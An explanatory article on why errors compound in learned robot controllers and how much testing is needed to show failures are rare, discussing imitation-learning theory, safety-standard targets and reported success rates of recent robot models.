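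Suppose the learned controller copies the expert's response to y and has to guess a response to x, so that u = ax − 0.75y. On machine 1, the next x is (1.5 + a)x, so x shrinks only if a is between −2.5 and −0.5. On machine 2, the next x is (a − 0.875)x, so x shrinks only if a is between −0.125 and 1.875. No value of a works for both, and the best compromise, −0.3125, makes x grow by about 19% a step on either machine, so an error of 1 mm becomes 31 mm after 20 steps. Each machine's expert knows the right response to x, but never had to use it during the recordings.

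The full proof adds a curved part to the task that no finite set of demonstrations can determine exactly, which makes a small first error unavoidable. It shows that for any method of learning a smooth, deterministic policy from demonstrations alone, there is a task on which the error grows by at least 5% a step until it reaches a ceiling. Growth of 5% a step multiplies the error by about 130 over 100 steps. If the machine is unstable when left alone, as a balancing robot is, the error can double at every step, whatever kind of policy the engineers use.

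In a simulation of the stable case, the policy's score on held-out demonstrations improved throughout training while its errors in use got worse, so the score alone would have misled an engineer. Random commands did better than the learned policies in the long run.

### Chunks and disturbed demonstrations

These are worst cases, and they can be avoided. Simchowitz and colleagues showed that errors don't grow exponentially under plain behaviour cloning if the demonstrations cover a wide enough spread of states. In the two-machine example, a few demonstrations with x away from zero would show the right response.

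*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyses two remedies that robot researchers already used. One is action chunking, also used in ACT, in which the robot carries out a whole chunk of commands before the policy receives a new observation. If the robot is stable by itself, any deviation shrinks during the chunk, and the policy has fewer chances to make it worse by responding badly. The paper proves that, for long enough chunks, the error over the whole task is at most a constant times the error on the demonstrations, however long the task is. The robot has to execute the whole chunk for this to work, so predicting eight commands but using only the first gives no such protection.

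A robot arm usually gets the necessary stability from the hand-written loop that drives its joints, so the guarantee for the learned policy depends on that programmed controller. Chunking also creates a safety risk, because the policy can't react to a new camera image until the chunk ends. If someone reaches into the tray halfway through a one-second chunk, the policy carries on for another half-second.

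For unstable machines, Zhang and colleagues recommend disturbing some of the demonstrations. A computer adds random noise to the expert's commands as the robot carries them out, but records the commands the expert intended. The noise repeatedly pushes the robot slightly off course, so the data show how the expert brings it back. Some demonstrations must be left undisturbed, because a policy trained only on disturbed ones can learn a slightly shifted path. The engineers collect all the data once, without DAgger's repeated rounds. On a simulated running robot, this method worked about as well as the more elaborate ones. The proof assumes that the machine responds smoothly, but a gripper does not when it makes and breaks contact with a metal part.

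### The horizon barrier

Soh and Lim (2026), in *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models*, made precise how the chances of success at each step multiply for VLAs that generate actions from random noise. They call an action "progress" if it breaks no physical constraint and leaves the goal reachable in the remaining steps. If γ is the policy's highest chance of progress at any step, from any state where success is still possible, then its chance of finishing a task of T steps is at most γᵀ.

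The theorem looks like the 0.99¹⁰⁰ calculation, but it doesn't assume that errors are independent, and it allows a slip to count as progress. If the arm drops a part with 50 steps left and needs only 30 to pick it up and place it, it can still reach the goal. The barrier is severe only when the policy risks an unrecoverable error at every step. The theorem doesn't establish how large that risk is for any actual vision-language-action model (VLA).

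Chunking reduces the number of stages that must succeed but makes each one harder. With ten chunks and a 95% chance of progress on each, the chance of completing the task is at most 60%, compared with 37% for 100 single steps at 99% each. If the chance per chunk falls to 90%, the limit drops to 35% and chunking no longer has an advantage.

Soh and Lim also considered robots that generate many plans and use a checker to choose one. If a task has 1,000 steps, each with a 99% chance of progress, only about 1 plan in 23,000 is valid. If the checker accepts every valid plan but also 1 in 1,000 bad ones, about 96% of the plans it accepts will be bad. The same checker catches errors earlier if the task is split into ten stages and each is checked separately. A stage then needs fewer than three attempts on average, and about 98% of the finished plans are valid.

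The theoretical results give very different rates of growth because they start from different assumptions.

| What the engineers have | How the loss can grow with T | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A low error on demonstrated states, and nothing else | As T² | Ross and Bagnell |
| Expert corrections in the policy's own states, and slips that are cheap to repair | In proportion to T | Ross and colleagues |
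| Exact matches, a consistent expert and a fixed total reward | Not at all | Foster and colleagues |
| Continuous actions, a stable machine, narrow demonstrations and a smooth policy | Exponentially, up to a ceiling | Simchowitz and colleagues |
| A stable machine and long enough executed chunks | Not at all, beyond a constant factor | Zhang and colleagues |

The T² and exponential rows describe the worst task that fits the assumptions, so a given robot may do much better. In experiments by Foster and colleagues, a simulated walker had continuous actions, yet its losses did not grow with the length of the run. Soh and Lim's barrier is compatible with every row because it takes the chance of progress as given, while the other results concern how high training can raise that chance.

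### Does retrying break the chain?

This makes recovery crucial, and recent experiments measure it directly. In *FAR*, Hao, Syed and colleagues (2026) trained policies on nine simulated handling tasks and allowed up to five attempts at each. After a failure, the arm returned to its starting pose, but the objects stayed where they had ended up.

| Average success | Six ManiSkill and RoboSuite tasks | Three RoboMimic tasks |
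|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 47.0% | 52.2% |
| Up to five attempts, same policy | 59.1% | 64.9% |
| Up to five attempts with FAR | 63.4% | 70.9% |

Most of the gain came from trying again, but it was much smaller than independent attempts would have produced. On the PokeCube task, the policy succeeded on the first attempt 36.0% of the time. At least one of five independent attempts would have succeeded about 89% of the time, but the actual figure was 37.3%. Hao and colleagues observed that the policy often repeated its mistake. A failed attempt can also leave the object in a harder position. Retrying helped much more with opening a door, where the success rate rose from 46.7% to 80.7%.

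FAR is designed to stop the repetition. A second network estimates how close each state is to success, and the software identifies the actions followed by the largest drops in that estimate. It then samples alternatives from the policy, keeps the more promising ones, and retrains the policy for a few seconds to make those actions more likely. It also adds small random changes to the next attempt. On a real arm, with three tasks and up to three attempts, FAR raised average success by 11.7 percentage points over a single attempt, or seven more successes in 60 runs.

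The gains levelled off as the number of attempts increased. FAR also relied on an outside signal to detect failed attempts, and Hao and colleagues say that exploration during recovery needs to be made safer. A more basic safety limit is that retrying can only finish an unfinished move, so it can't undo an injury from the first attempt, such as a crushed hand.

Without recovery, robots fail more often on longer tasks. *HELM* (Zeng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenVLA completed 91.2% of simulated tasks averaging 2.3 subgoals, but only 58.4% of those averaging 5.8. If subgoals failed independently and at the same rate in both sets, OpenVLA would have completed about 79% of the longer tasks. Compounding errors would produce such a shortfall, though the longer tasks may also have harder subgoals.

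Two annotators reviewed 83 failures from 200 of the longer runs. They attributed 41% to memory errors, such as the robot trying to put away a mug it had already put away. Another 33% involved an unworkable action that nothing had checked, and in 26% the robot carried on after a failed action as if it had worked. These shares are approximate at best, because they add up to exactly 100% even though 18% of the failures reportedly had more than one cause.

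Zeng and colleagues then added a memory of earlier stages, a network that predicts whether an action will fail, and a controller that returns the robot to an earlier state. Success on the longer tasks rose to 81.5%. They also deliberately disturbed some runs by moving an object up to 5 cm or flipping the gripper between open and closed. The original policy recovered from 12.3% of these disturbances and the extended system from 54.2%. Real robots often can't return to an earlier state, and a version that had to recover from its current state recovered from 38.7% of them. All these tests took place in simulation.

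### Feedback in a programmed controller

A programmed tracking loop routinely corrects a 5 cm displacement of the gripper. The rule in the earlier stability example reduces an error of that size to less than 1 mm in six steps. Even with small command errors, the gripper stays close to its target whether the task lasts 100 steps or 10,000. The errors don't compound because the rule gives the right correction at every distance.

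That only works for the quantities in the engineers' model, though. If the part slips out of the gripper on the way to the tray, the tracking loop will still move the empty gripper accurately to the tray. To recover, the program needs a separate rule, such as "if the grip sensor reads empty, go back to the belt and look again". Somebody has to anticipate that case, and also the case where the part has fallen between the belt and the tray. A learned policy might pick up the fallen part without such a rule if its training data included something similar.

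The success rates of individual steps also multiply in hand-written programs. If ten stages each work 99% of the time and there are no retries, the whole program works about 90% of the time. But an engineer can write a check after each stage and make the robot arm stop if the result matches none of the expected cases. A cloned policy outputs another action for every image it receives, however far that image is from anything in the demonstrations, unless its developers add a way to stop.

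## How much testing it takes to show that failures are rare

When nobody can prove that a controller is safe, engineers can run it many times and count the failures. An afternoon of trials will reveal a common failure, such as the factory arm dropping one part in ten, but showing that a failure almost never happens takes far longer.

### What a clean run of trials shows

Suppose the arm fails on any given move with probability p, whatever happened on earlier moves. It then completes n moves without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A large p makes a long clean run unlikely, so engineers ask which value of p would produce one only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

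p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a robot completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. If the true rate were any higher, n trials would include at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The 3 is roughly the natural logarithm of 20, and for 99% confidence it becomes 4.6.

Gao and colleagues put the upper bound on the failure rate at 13.9% after 20 trials without a failure, and at 5.8% after 50. A robot that succeeds in all 20 trials could still fail about one time in seven. Many robot experiments use fewer trials. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveyed 113 learning methods for robot hands and found that reported success rates were most often based on ten physical trials. Ten trials without a failure give a bound of 26%. Nineteen of the papers that tested a physical robot did not state the number of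 trials.

Each observed failure loosens the bound. With one failure the 3 becomes about 4.7, and with two it becomes 6.3. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses the exact version of this calculation, the Clopper–Pearson bound, to help a buyer decide whether to accept a policy that the seller won't let anyone inspect. It counts an episode as a failure if the policy misses its goal or exceeds a safety limit, so a policy can't pass by stopping early. Showing a failure rate below 5% takes 59 episodes with no failures, or 93 with one.

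The factory arm makes 10,000 moves a day, so one day without harm gives an upper bound on the rate of harm of about 3 in 10,000 moves. Even the dangerous policy A from the earlier comparison would have many such days. To show that program B does harm at most once in 10 million moves, engineers would need 30 million moves without harm, which would take a little over eight years.

### Telling two policies apart

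Engineers often want to know whether a new policy is better than the old one. Suppose the old one succeeds 60% of the time and the new one 70%. With 20 trials each, the measured difference has a standard error of 15 percentage points, larger than the true 10-point difference, so the worse policy will quite often succeed in more trials.

A conventional test counts a difference as significant when it exceeds about 1.96 standard errors, which limits false alarms to 5%. A real difference must be about 2.8 standard errors to be detected 80% of the time. Gao and colleagues calculate that each policy needs about 356 trials for a 10-point gap to equal 2.8 standard errors. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of trials needed. Abuelsamen reports that even a 20-point gap isn't statistically significant with 20 trials per policy, and cites a Toyota Research Institute team's warning that many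 robotics papers may be measuring noise.

### Dangerous failures per hour

Safety engineers usually state their targets as dangerous failures per hour. The targets apply to a safety function, such as stopping the arm when someone breaks the light beam, and a dangerous failure leaves people without that protection. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). ISO 13849, which covers the safety-related parts of machine controls, defines five performance levels (PLs), from a to e. Each level limits the rate of dangerous failures, and both standards also set requirements for design and development.

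Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels an overview of system design risk analysis* lists the hourly failure rates for the SILs, and Ladkin's *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (2015) gives the number of failure-free hours needed to demonstrate each rate. The table applies the same calculation to the PLs.

| Dangerous failures per hour, below | IEC 61508 | ISO 13849 | Clean hours for 95% confidence | Years for one robot running nonstop |
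|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | – | PL a | 30,000 | 3.4 |
| 1 in 100,000 | SIL 1 | PL b | 300,000 | 34 |
| 3 in 1 million | SIL 1 | PL c | 1 million | 114 |
| 1 in 1 million | SIL 2 | PL d | 3 million | 342 |
| 1 in 10 million | SIL 3 | PL e | 30 million | 3,420 |
| 1 in 100 million | SIL 4 | – | 300 million | 34,200 |

Program B causes harm about once in 24,000 hours. A safety function that failed dangerously at that rate would reach only the lowest performance level.

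A thousand identical arms could collect 3 million hours in 125 days. Testing is also much easier for a function that has to act only rarely, such as an emergency shutdown. IEC 61508 rates these functions by failures per demand, and SIL 3 means fewer than one failure per 1,000 demands. About 3,000 demands without a failure are enough to show that, and a test rig that triggers the function every ten seconds would finish in under nine hours.

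IEC 61508 doesn't require such a count for software. It treats software faults as design errors, not random failures, and recommends development methods for each level. In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) argue that software still inherits the failure limit of the function it serves. They knew of very few cases where anyone had adequately shown an assessor that software met that limit.

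### One failure in a billion hours

Aircraft makers face a stricter target of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), written at NASA's Langley Research Center, explains why testing can't establish that a program meets this target. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reaches much the same conclusion by a different argument.

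Butler and Finelli reasoned that software can have a failure rate, even though it doesn't wear out, because its inputs arrive unpredictably and some of them trigger a fault. They considered a system that should fail at most once in a billion ten-hour flights, or once in 10 billion hours. At that rate, testers would wait over a million years, on average, to see one copy fail. Running 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait to 114 years, but one failure is too few for a good estimate of the rate.

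Littlewood and Strigini put the problem in terms of belief. Suppose an observer starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for t₀ hours without failure. Under their assumptions, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After the program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, there is a 50% chance that it will fail within the next 1,000. It must run for a billion hours without failing before an observer can give it a 50% chance of running for another billion without failing.

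Engineers had hoped to shorten testing with reliability growth models, which track how the failure rate falls as programmers fix bugs and project the trend forward. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from six programs. In one of them, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the aircraft target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years of running. The most favourable of the six programs would need 45,000 years to find its last bug.

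Large bugs show up early, so the ones that remain are those that rarely cause errors. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one, so engineers have to run the repaired program for a long time again to be confident that it hasn't.

Another proposal was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and to use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two or more fail on the same run about three times in a trillion. At one run per second, the system then fails about once in 100 million hours. But if the versions tend to fail on the same inputs, the rate could be as high as one failure in 100 hours.

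It is too hard to test whether different versions of a program fail independently. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. That is about 300 times as often as independence would predict, yet 100 years of testing would probably not catch a single joint failure. Where researchers could measure independence, they did not find it. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than chance would explain. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are difficult, so an input that makes one team's program fail is more likely to make another's fail too.

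Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either accept a lower target or give up trying to demonstrate the higher one by experiment. Engineers would then have to use extrapolation, or reasoning without experiments, to choose between methods such as voting and formal proof.

Littlewood and Strigini examined the other kinds of evidence and found each useful but weak. If a development method has succeeded on all ten previous projects, someone who began with no opinion of it would give it an 11 in 12 chance of succeeding on the next. A proof can contain errors, and it applies only to a description of the world. Combining several kinds of evidence helps, but not by the several orders of magnitude required. Littlewood and Strigini recommended simple designs, small changes to trusted designs, and separate, simple subsystems for safety-critical functions. They also recommended arranging the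 surroundings so that no program has to be that reliable. British nuclear guidelines, for example, did not let anyone assume that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed greater reliability also had to have separate protection.

### What this leaves for a learned policy

Both papers were about software that people wrote and could read. Most of the evidence they suggest in place of testing is harder to obtain for a learned policy. A VLA with 3 billion weights isn't a simple design, an engineer can't check that retraining has changed it only slightly, and existing proof methods handle only much smaller networks or narrower properties. Voting among policies looks no more promising, because policies trained on the same demonstrations have all missed the same cases.

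Overload testing doesn't solve this problem either. A bridge that holds twice its normal load will hold the normal load, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that this reasoning rarely works for software, because particular combinations of inputs trigger its failures. Learned policies have a similar weakness. Small changes to a scene make some VLAs fail, and nobody has a scale of difficulty that ranks the changed scenes as harder.

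The recommendation to separate safety functions still applies, since a light beam and a stop circuit can protect people whatever controls the arm. Testing alone may also be enough where the required reliability is modest. Littlewood and Strigini mention robotic surgery, where people already make many errors, so a moderately dependable robot might reduce the risk. A few thousand trials can establish a failure rate of one in 1,000, even if no one understands the policy.

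### Comparing a car with human drivers

Human performance is sometimes a harder target. American drivers are involved in about one death per 100 million miles. To show that a driverless car does no worse, its makers would need to test it for about 300 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take almost 14 years to cover that distance.

Showing an improvement takes much longer. Suppose the car's true rate is 20% lower than the human one. A count of 100 deaths has a standard error of about 10, or 10%, so the makers would need roughly 100 deaths to distinguish a 20% difference from chance. At the car's lower rate, that would take 12.5 billion miles. In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) did this kind of calculation for several measures of safety and got results ranging from hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles.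 They concluded that test driving alone can't demonstrate safety with respect to deaths and injuries before a car goes on sale.

Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, replied that crashes might be a better measure than deaths, since seat belts and air bags will still prevent many crashes from being fatal. Bishop read one of the study's graphs as showing that a million miles (100 cars driving 10,000 miles each) would be enough to compare crash rates. Engineers could do something similar for a robot arm by counting every unplanned contact with a person. They would still have to know how often contact causes injury, which could differ between a programmed arm and a learned one.

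### When trials count for less

The 3/n rule requires independent trials, but robot trials often share a table, an operator or lighting conditions. Suppose testers run ten trials in each of five setups, and the setup alone decides whether the robot succeeds. Their 50 trials without a failure then count as only five independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 5.8% to 45%. GS and colleagues avoid this in simulation by drawing a new starting state and new noise for every episode. Gao and colleagues suggest that testers of physical robots analyse their results by task, run or site, and say that adding sites can be worth more than repeating the training.

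According to Ladkin, testers also have to detect every failure for these formulas to apply. An automatic scoring program that checks only whether the robot achieved its goal will record no failure when the robot did so unsafely.

The trials must represent the conditions of use, too. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software with a hidden maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. Its operating records look excellent because they contain no such inputs. But a new customer whose equipment occasionally sends that combination will see regular failures. In another case, the developer of a moderately critical program assured assessors that the program didn't use GPS. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly.

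Ladkin applies this condition strictly. A company might have logs of 100 million failure-free hours on an operating system, more than three times what SIL 3 requires. Ladkin objects that practically every run has a unique sequence of inputs, so nobody could show that future inputs will match the logged ones. His standard seems too strict, because a random sample can represent a population without containing every member of it. But a robot's test conditions are seldom a random sample of the places where customers will use it, and nobody can list all the ways one kitchen differs from another.

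Trials run before a policy is retrained are evidence about the old weights, and more careful sampling can't fix that. After a small change to a hand-written program, engineers have some reason to keep counting earlier trials of behaviour the change can't affect, but retraining can affect any behaviour. Suppose a company runs 1,000 arms nonstop and retrains their shared policy every 30 days. Each version collects 720,000 hours, so even with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is one in 240,000 hours. If only the current version's hours count, the company will never show a rate below one failure in a million hours, however many years it operates. To do that, it would need to retrain less often, run over 4,000 arms, or find some other argument that the new policy is at least as safe as the old one.

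### Getting more from each trial

Recent methods reduce the number of trials needed for a comparison. A sequential test lets engineers look at the results after every trial and stop once the evidence is strong enough. They can't do this with an ordinary test, because each extra look raises the risk of mistaking a chance difference for a real one. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) presents a sequential test for trials that end in success or failure, and reports that it reduced the number of trials by up to 32%.

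Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extended the idea to graded scores, such as the share of subtasks completed. Their test resembles a series of bets that the new policy is better. The stake starts at 1, and after each pair of trials a computer multiplies it by

1 + ξ × (new policy's score − old policy's score)

The computer sets ξ, a number between 0 and 1, before each pair. If the new policy is no better, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. Engineers can therefore stop testing when the stake reaches 20 and declare an improvement with 95% confidence. With ξ fixed at 0.5 and scores of 0 or 1, eight straight wins would take the stake to 25.6.

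Snyder and colleagues applied both sequential tests to recorded comparisons on ten tasks, half of them in simulation. The table gives the total number of trials for both policies.

| | Fixed number of trials | Sequential, success or failure | Sequential, graded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, five tasks | 2,000 | 1,280 | 598 |
| Physical robots, five tasks | 500 | 376 | 286 |

In the tests on physical robots, graded scores distinguished the two policies on four tasks, while scoring only success or failure did so on two. The method still needs independent trials.

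Matched trials also save effort. Testers start both policies from the same arrangement of objects and compare the results pair by pair, so differences between arrangements mostly cancel out. Abuelsamen calculates that 57 pairs can reveal a 20-point difference that would otherwise take about 100 trials of each policy. This assumes that the policies get different results on 30% of the pairs, a figure that published studies don't report.

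Testers can also pair physical trials with simulated ones and use the differences to correct a larger set of simulations. Abuelsamen describes a version by Badithela and colleagues that saves up to a quarter of the physical trials when the two kinds of result agree closely, and none when they are unrelated. In one case the results agreed very poorly, with a policy succeeding in 6 of 50 simulated trials and 47 of 50 physical ones.

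These savings mostly apply to comparing how well robots do their tasks, and they can't shorten the wait for evidence that harm is rare. A robot that harms someone once per million hours on average has about a 5% chance of running for 3 million hours without harm, and a greater chance of completing any shorter run without harm. So no test that uses only the robot's own record can approve it sooner and still keep the risk of wrongly approving such a robot at 5%. A sequential test can still reject a bad robot early. Graded scores might help if they measured something related to harm, such as the smallest distance between the arm and a person, but someone would have to establish how that distance relates to injuries.

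Evidence from before the trials can reduce the amount of testing needed. In a simple version of Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer's earlier confidence counts as b hours already completed without failure. After t₀ more hours without failure, the program has an even chance of running for another b + t₀ hours without failing. For an even chance of a million more such hours after a 1,000-hour test, b must be 999,000, so nearly all the confidence has to come from before the test.

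A December 2025 mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, makes the same point about driverless cars. Its author and colleagues had reworked Kalra and Paddock's problem to ask how much driving adds to the confidence developers already have. This is more realistic, because developers take precautions before they build a car. Later work allowed for changes to the car or its use. Strong claims were still hard to prove, and the result depended heavily on the initial confidence. For a light-beam stop, that confidence can come from a short circuit diagram and decades of experience with similar devices. A newly retrained policy has neither, so its developers can justify only a small b.

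## Success rates of learned robots in trials

Companies that build learned robots now report success rates of 96 to 99% on some factory and packing tasks. The rates are much lower in places the robots haven't seen before. Companies often leave out the number of attempts, which is needed to calculate a confidence bound.

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, a 2025 study from the Toyota Research Institute, is one of the largest careful tests. It compared policies trained on many tasks with policies trained on a single task, using 1,800 runs on real robots and 47,000 in simulation. The trials were randomised and blind, so operators couldn't favour one policy when setting out the objects. Policies that were first trained on many tasks succeeded more often and needed less data to learn a new one.

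Even 1,800 runs give only rough success rates once researchers divide them among policies and tasks. Groups of 50 yield 36 success rates, and for a policy that succeeds 80% of the time, the measured rate has a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish a good policy from a mediocre one, but an event that happens once in 10,000 runs would probably not occur in any of the 1,800.

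### Long runs without a failure

Generalist, a Californian company, announced its general-purpose robot model GEN-1 in April 2026. The Robot Report's *Generalist introduces GEN-1 general-purpose model for physical AI* (2026) gives the company's figures. GEN-1 succeeded on average 99% of the time on a chosen set of tasks, compared with 64% for the company's previous model and 19% for models trained on those tasks from scratch. GEN-1 was pretrained on half a million hours of recordings from devices worn by people, then trained on about an hour of robot data for each task.

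The company also showed GEN-1 working for long stretches. In one demonstration, GEN-1 put together kits of car parts for more than an hour. The company gave counts for the other five demonstrations. If each count is a complete test, with no failures and no omitted runs, the 3/n rule gives these bounds.

| Task | Completed in a row | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Packing blocks | More than 1,800 | 0.17% |
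| Servicing robot vacuums | More than 200 | 1.5% |
| Folding boxes | More than 200 | 1.5% |
| Packing phones | More than 100 | 3.0% |
| Folding T-shirts | 86 | 3.5% |

The bounds don't hold if Generalist picked its best runs. Suppose the robot makes a mistake on one shirt in 20. It has only a 1.2% chance of folding the next 86 without a mistake, but if it keeps folding, it will produce a streak of 86 after about 1,600 shirts on average. A company that filmed everything could then publish only that streak.

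Selection weakens the block-packing bound too, though getting a lucky streak would take many more attempts than in the shirt-folding case. A robot that fails on 0.3% of blocks, nearly twice the bound, would need to attempt about 74,000 blocks on average to pack 1,800 in a row without a failure. At a 1% failure rate, it would need about 7 billion. So the block-packing result is good evidence of a failure rate below 1% even if Generalist chose the run, whereas the shirt-folding result is compatible with a much worse policy.

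The 99% average can hide a lower success rate on one task. If the robot did five tasks perfectly and folded 94% of shirts, its average over the six would be 99%. Generalist itself said that some tasks would need a success rate above 99% to be useful in practice.

These rates also include attempts in which something went wrong and the robot recovered. When someone knocked a washer in the robot's grip, the robot could set it down and grasp it again, or use its other hand. Generalist said such behaviour was well outside the training data. These recoveries raise the success rate but make the robot harder to predict, since an engineer who had studied every demonstration still wouldn't know which recovery to expect.

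### Two tests of Gemini Robotics 2.5

In November 2026, Parada (2026) introduced Google DeepMind's newest VLA in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* as the company's most capable. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that DeepMind evaluated the model on more than 200 tasks in the laboratory, and that the model reached 96% in a separate pilot with Mercedes-Benz, for which DeepMind disclosed neither the number of trials nor their duration. The headline of Le Fil Robotique's *Gemini Robotics 2.5 de Google atteint 96 % lors d'un essai* (2026) combines the two tests, saying that the model reached 96% in a factory trial on 200 tasks, although the article's text makes clear that they were separate.

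The pilot took place on working production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot, Apptronik's Apollo 2, picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line would use them. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) explains that a second model kept track of the workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands, so the 96% is the result of both models working together.

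A 96% success rate doesn't show how precisely the true failure rate is known unless the number of trials is also reported. If the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, the 95% upper bound on its true failure rate is 17.6%. The bound falls to 12.1% with 48 successes in 50 attempts, and to a little under 6% with 480 in 500.

What the success rate means also depends on what DeepMind counted as one attempt. If an attempt is a single bracket, the robot would fill a ten-bracket container correctly only about 66% of the time, assuming independent errors and no corrections. If it is a whole container of ten, the robot would get about 99.6% of its brackets right.

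DeepMind reported its laboratory results mainly as relative gains. Success rates rose by 30 to 100% over earlier models, depending on the type of task, and the robots worked 20 to 30% faster. A gain of 100% means that the rate doubled, for example from 40% to 80%. The technology outlet 智东西 gives some actual rates in *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). The new model closed the lid of a toolbox in 93% of attempts, a task its predecessor never completed. It took a hanging mug down and put it on a table in 75% of attempts, up from 29%. It swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52% of attempts, up from zero, so a model that sorts brackets well can still fail at another task about half the time.

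### Familiar and unfamiliar settings

Success rates are hard to compare without knowing whether the robots were tested in familiar settings or new ones. On a production line, the task and parts stay the same, and developers can collect demonstrations where the robot will work. A stranger's kitchen has cupboards, lighting and clutter that differ from those in the demonstrations. The research group Epoch AI separated familiar settings from new ones when it rated robots on household and assembly tasks in February 2026.

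The American company Figure has produced both a demonstration of the usual kind and a test in new places. In January 2026 its Helix 02 humanoid unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in a full-sized kitchen. *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task* (Ngo, 2026) reports that this took four minutes and 61 separate movements, with no human help. The demonstration is impressive evidence of what the robot can do, but it gives almost no information about how often the robot succeeds, because after one success in one trial the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is still 95%.

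In September 2026 Figure tested a later version, Helix 2.5, in 30 homes new to the robot, which completed 56% of whole tasks. This result is more informative than the dishwasher film because it includes failures. Its margin of error is still wide because attempts in the same home share rooms and furniture. If success depended mostly on the home, the test would be worth about 30 independent trials, with a margin of about 18 percentage points either way.

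Scoring whole tasks is stricter than scoring individual movements. A robot with a 99% chance of success on each movement, and no way to correct mistakes, would finish a 61-movement task about 54% of the time. So the gap between 99% on a packing task and 56% on household chores may be due as much to the length of the chores as to the unfamiliar homes. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to test the same chores in homes the robot knows.

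*Embodied First Exam*, a November 2026 benchmark, makes tasks even less familiar by providing no demonstrations. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave simulated robots to coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs and revise them after seeing the results. An agent could move the robot directly, write a program to control it or train a policy. The full exam has 1,156 tasks on 47 kinds of robot, from untying knots to playing football. The researchers dropped tasks that they judged easy or that a screening agent had solved, and reported results on 456 hard ones, so scores would probably be higher on the full exam.

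Each task ran in up to three settings. In the Standard setting, the agent received only the robot's sensor readings and usually couldn't restart. The simulation paused while the agent computed its next step. In the Realtime setting, the simulation didn't pause. In the Privileged setting, the agent could read the exact state of the simulated world and reset it without limit before submitting an answer. Every agent had one attempt at each test.

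| Model | Standard, 456 tests | Privileged, 391 tests | Realtime, 54 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 33.6% | 77.5% | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 25.0% | 59.3% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 24.1% | 42.7% | 9.3% |

On the 391 tasks that had both versions, GPT-6 Astra solved 77% with privileged access and 30% without it. Wang and colleagues found that resets helped this agent more than knowing exactly where the objects were. With unlimited resets, an agent can undo a dangerous mistake and try again, which a robot in someone's kitchen can't do. Agents also did worse when the simulation didn't pause for them. On the 54 tasks with both versions, Gemini 4 Argon solved 15 when the simulation waited and 5 when it didn't.

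Most failures came early, usually at the first stage of a task, such as opening the fridge before putting a tomato inside, so small errors building up over a long task can't fully explain the low scores. The exam doesn't measure VLAs trained for a particular job, so its scores can't be compared with GEN-1's 99%. It gives a rough idea of how well a capable general system controls an unfamiliar robot without practice.

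### Time between interventions

Researchers usually measure success rates over separate attempts, with a person tidying the scene before each one. In a warehouse, the robot has to start each attempt from wherever the last one ended. *Habilis-β* (Tommoro Robotics, 2026) reports that some models with high success rates on single attempts got worse quickly when they had to repeat a task. Objects drifted out of place, and the robot faced starting positions that weren't in its training demonstrations.

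The company therefore ran its robots continuously, usually for an hour, and recorded an intervention whenever one needed outside help. The mean time between interventions is

MTBI = T / K

where T is the length of the run and K is the number of interventions. A run of 3,600 seconds with 36 interventions has an MTBI of 100 seconds. An intervention occurred when the robot exceeded the time limit for a task or when an operator aborted the run, for instance with the emergency stop.

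Tommoro compared its VLA, Habilis-β, with π0.5, a widely used model, on a humanoid robot doing logistics work.

| One-hour run on the physical robot | Habilis-β | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 124 | 19 |
| Success rate | 82.7% | 19.6% |
| Mean time between interventions | 137.4 seconds | 46.1 seconds |

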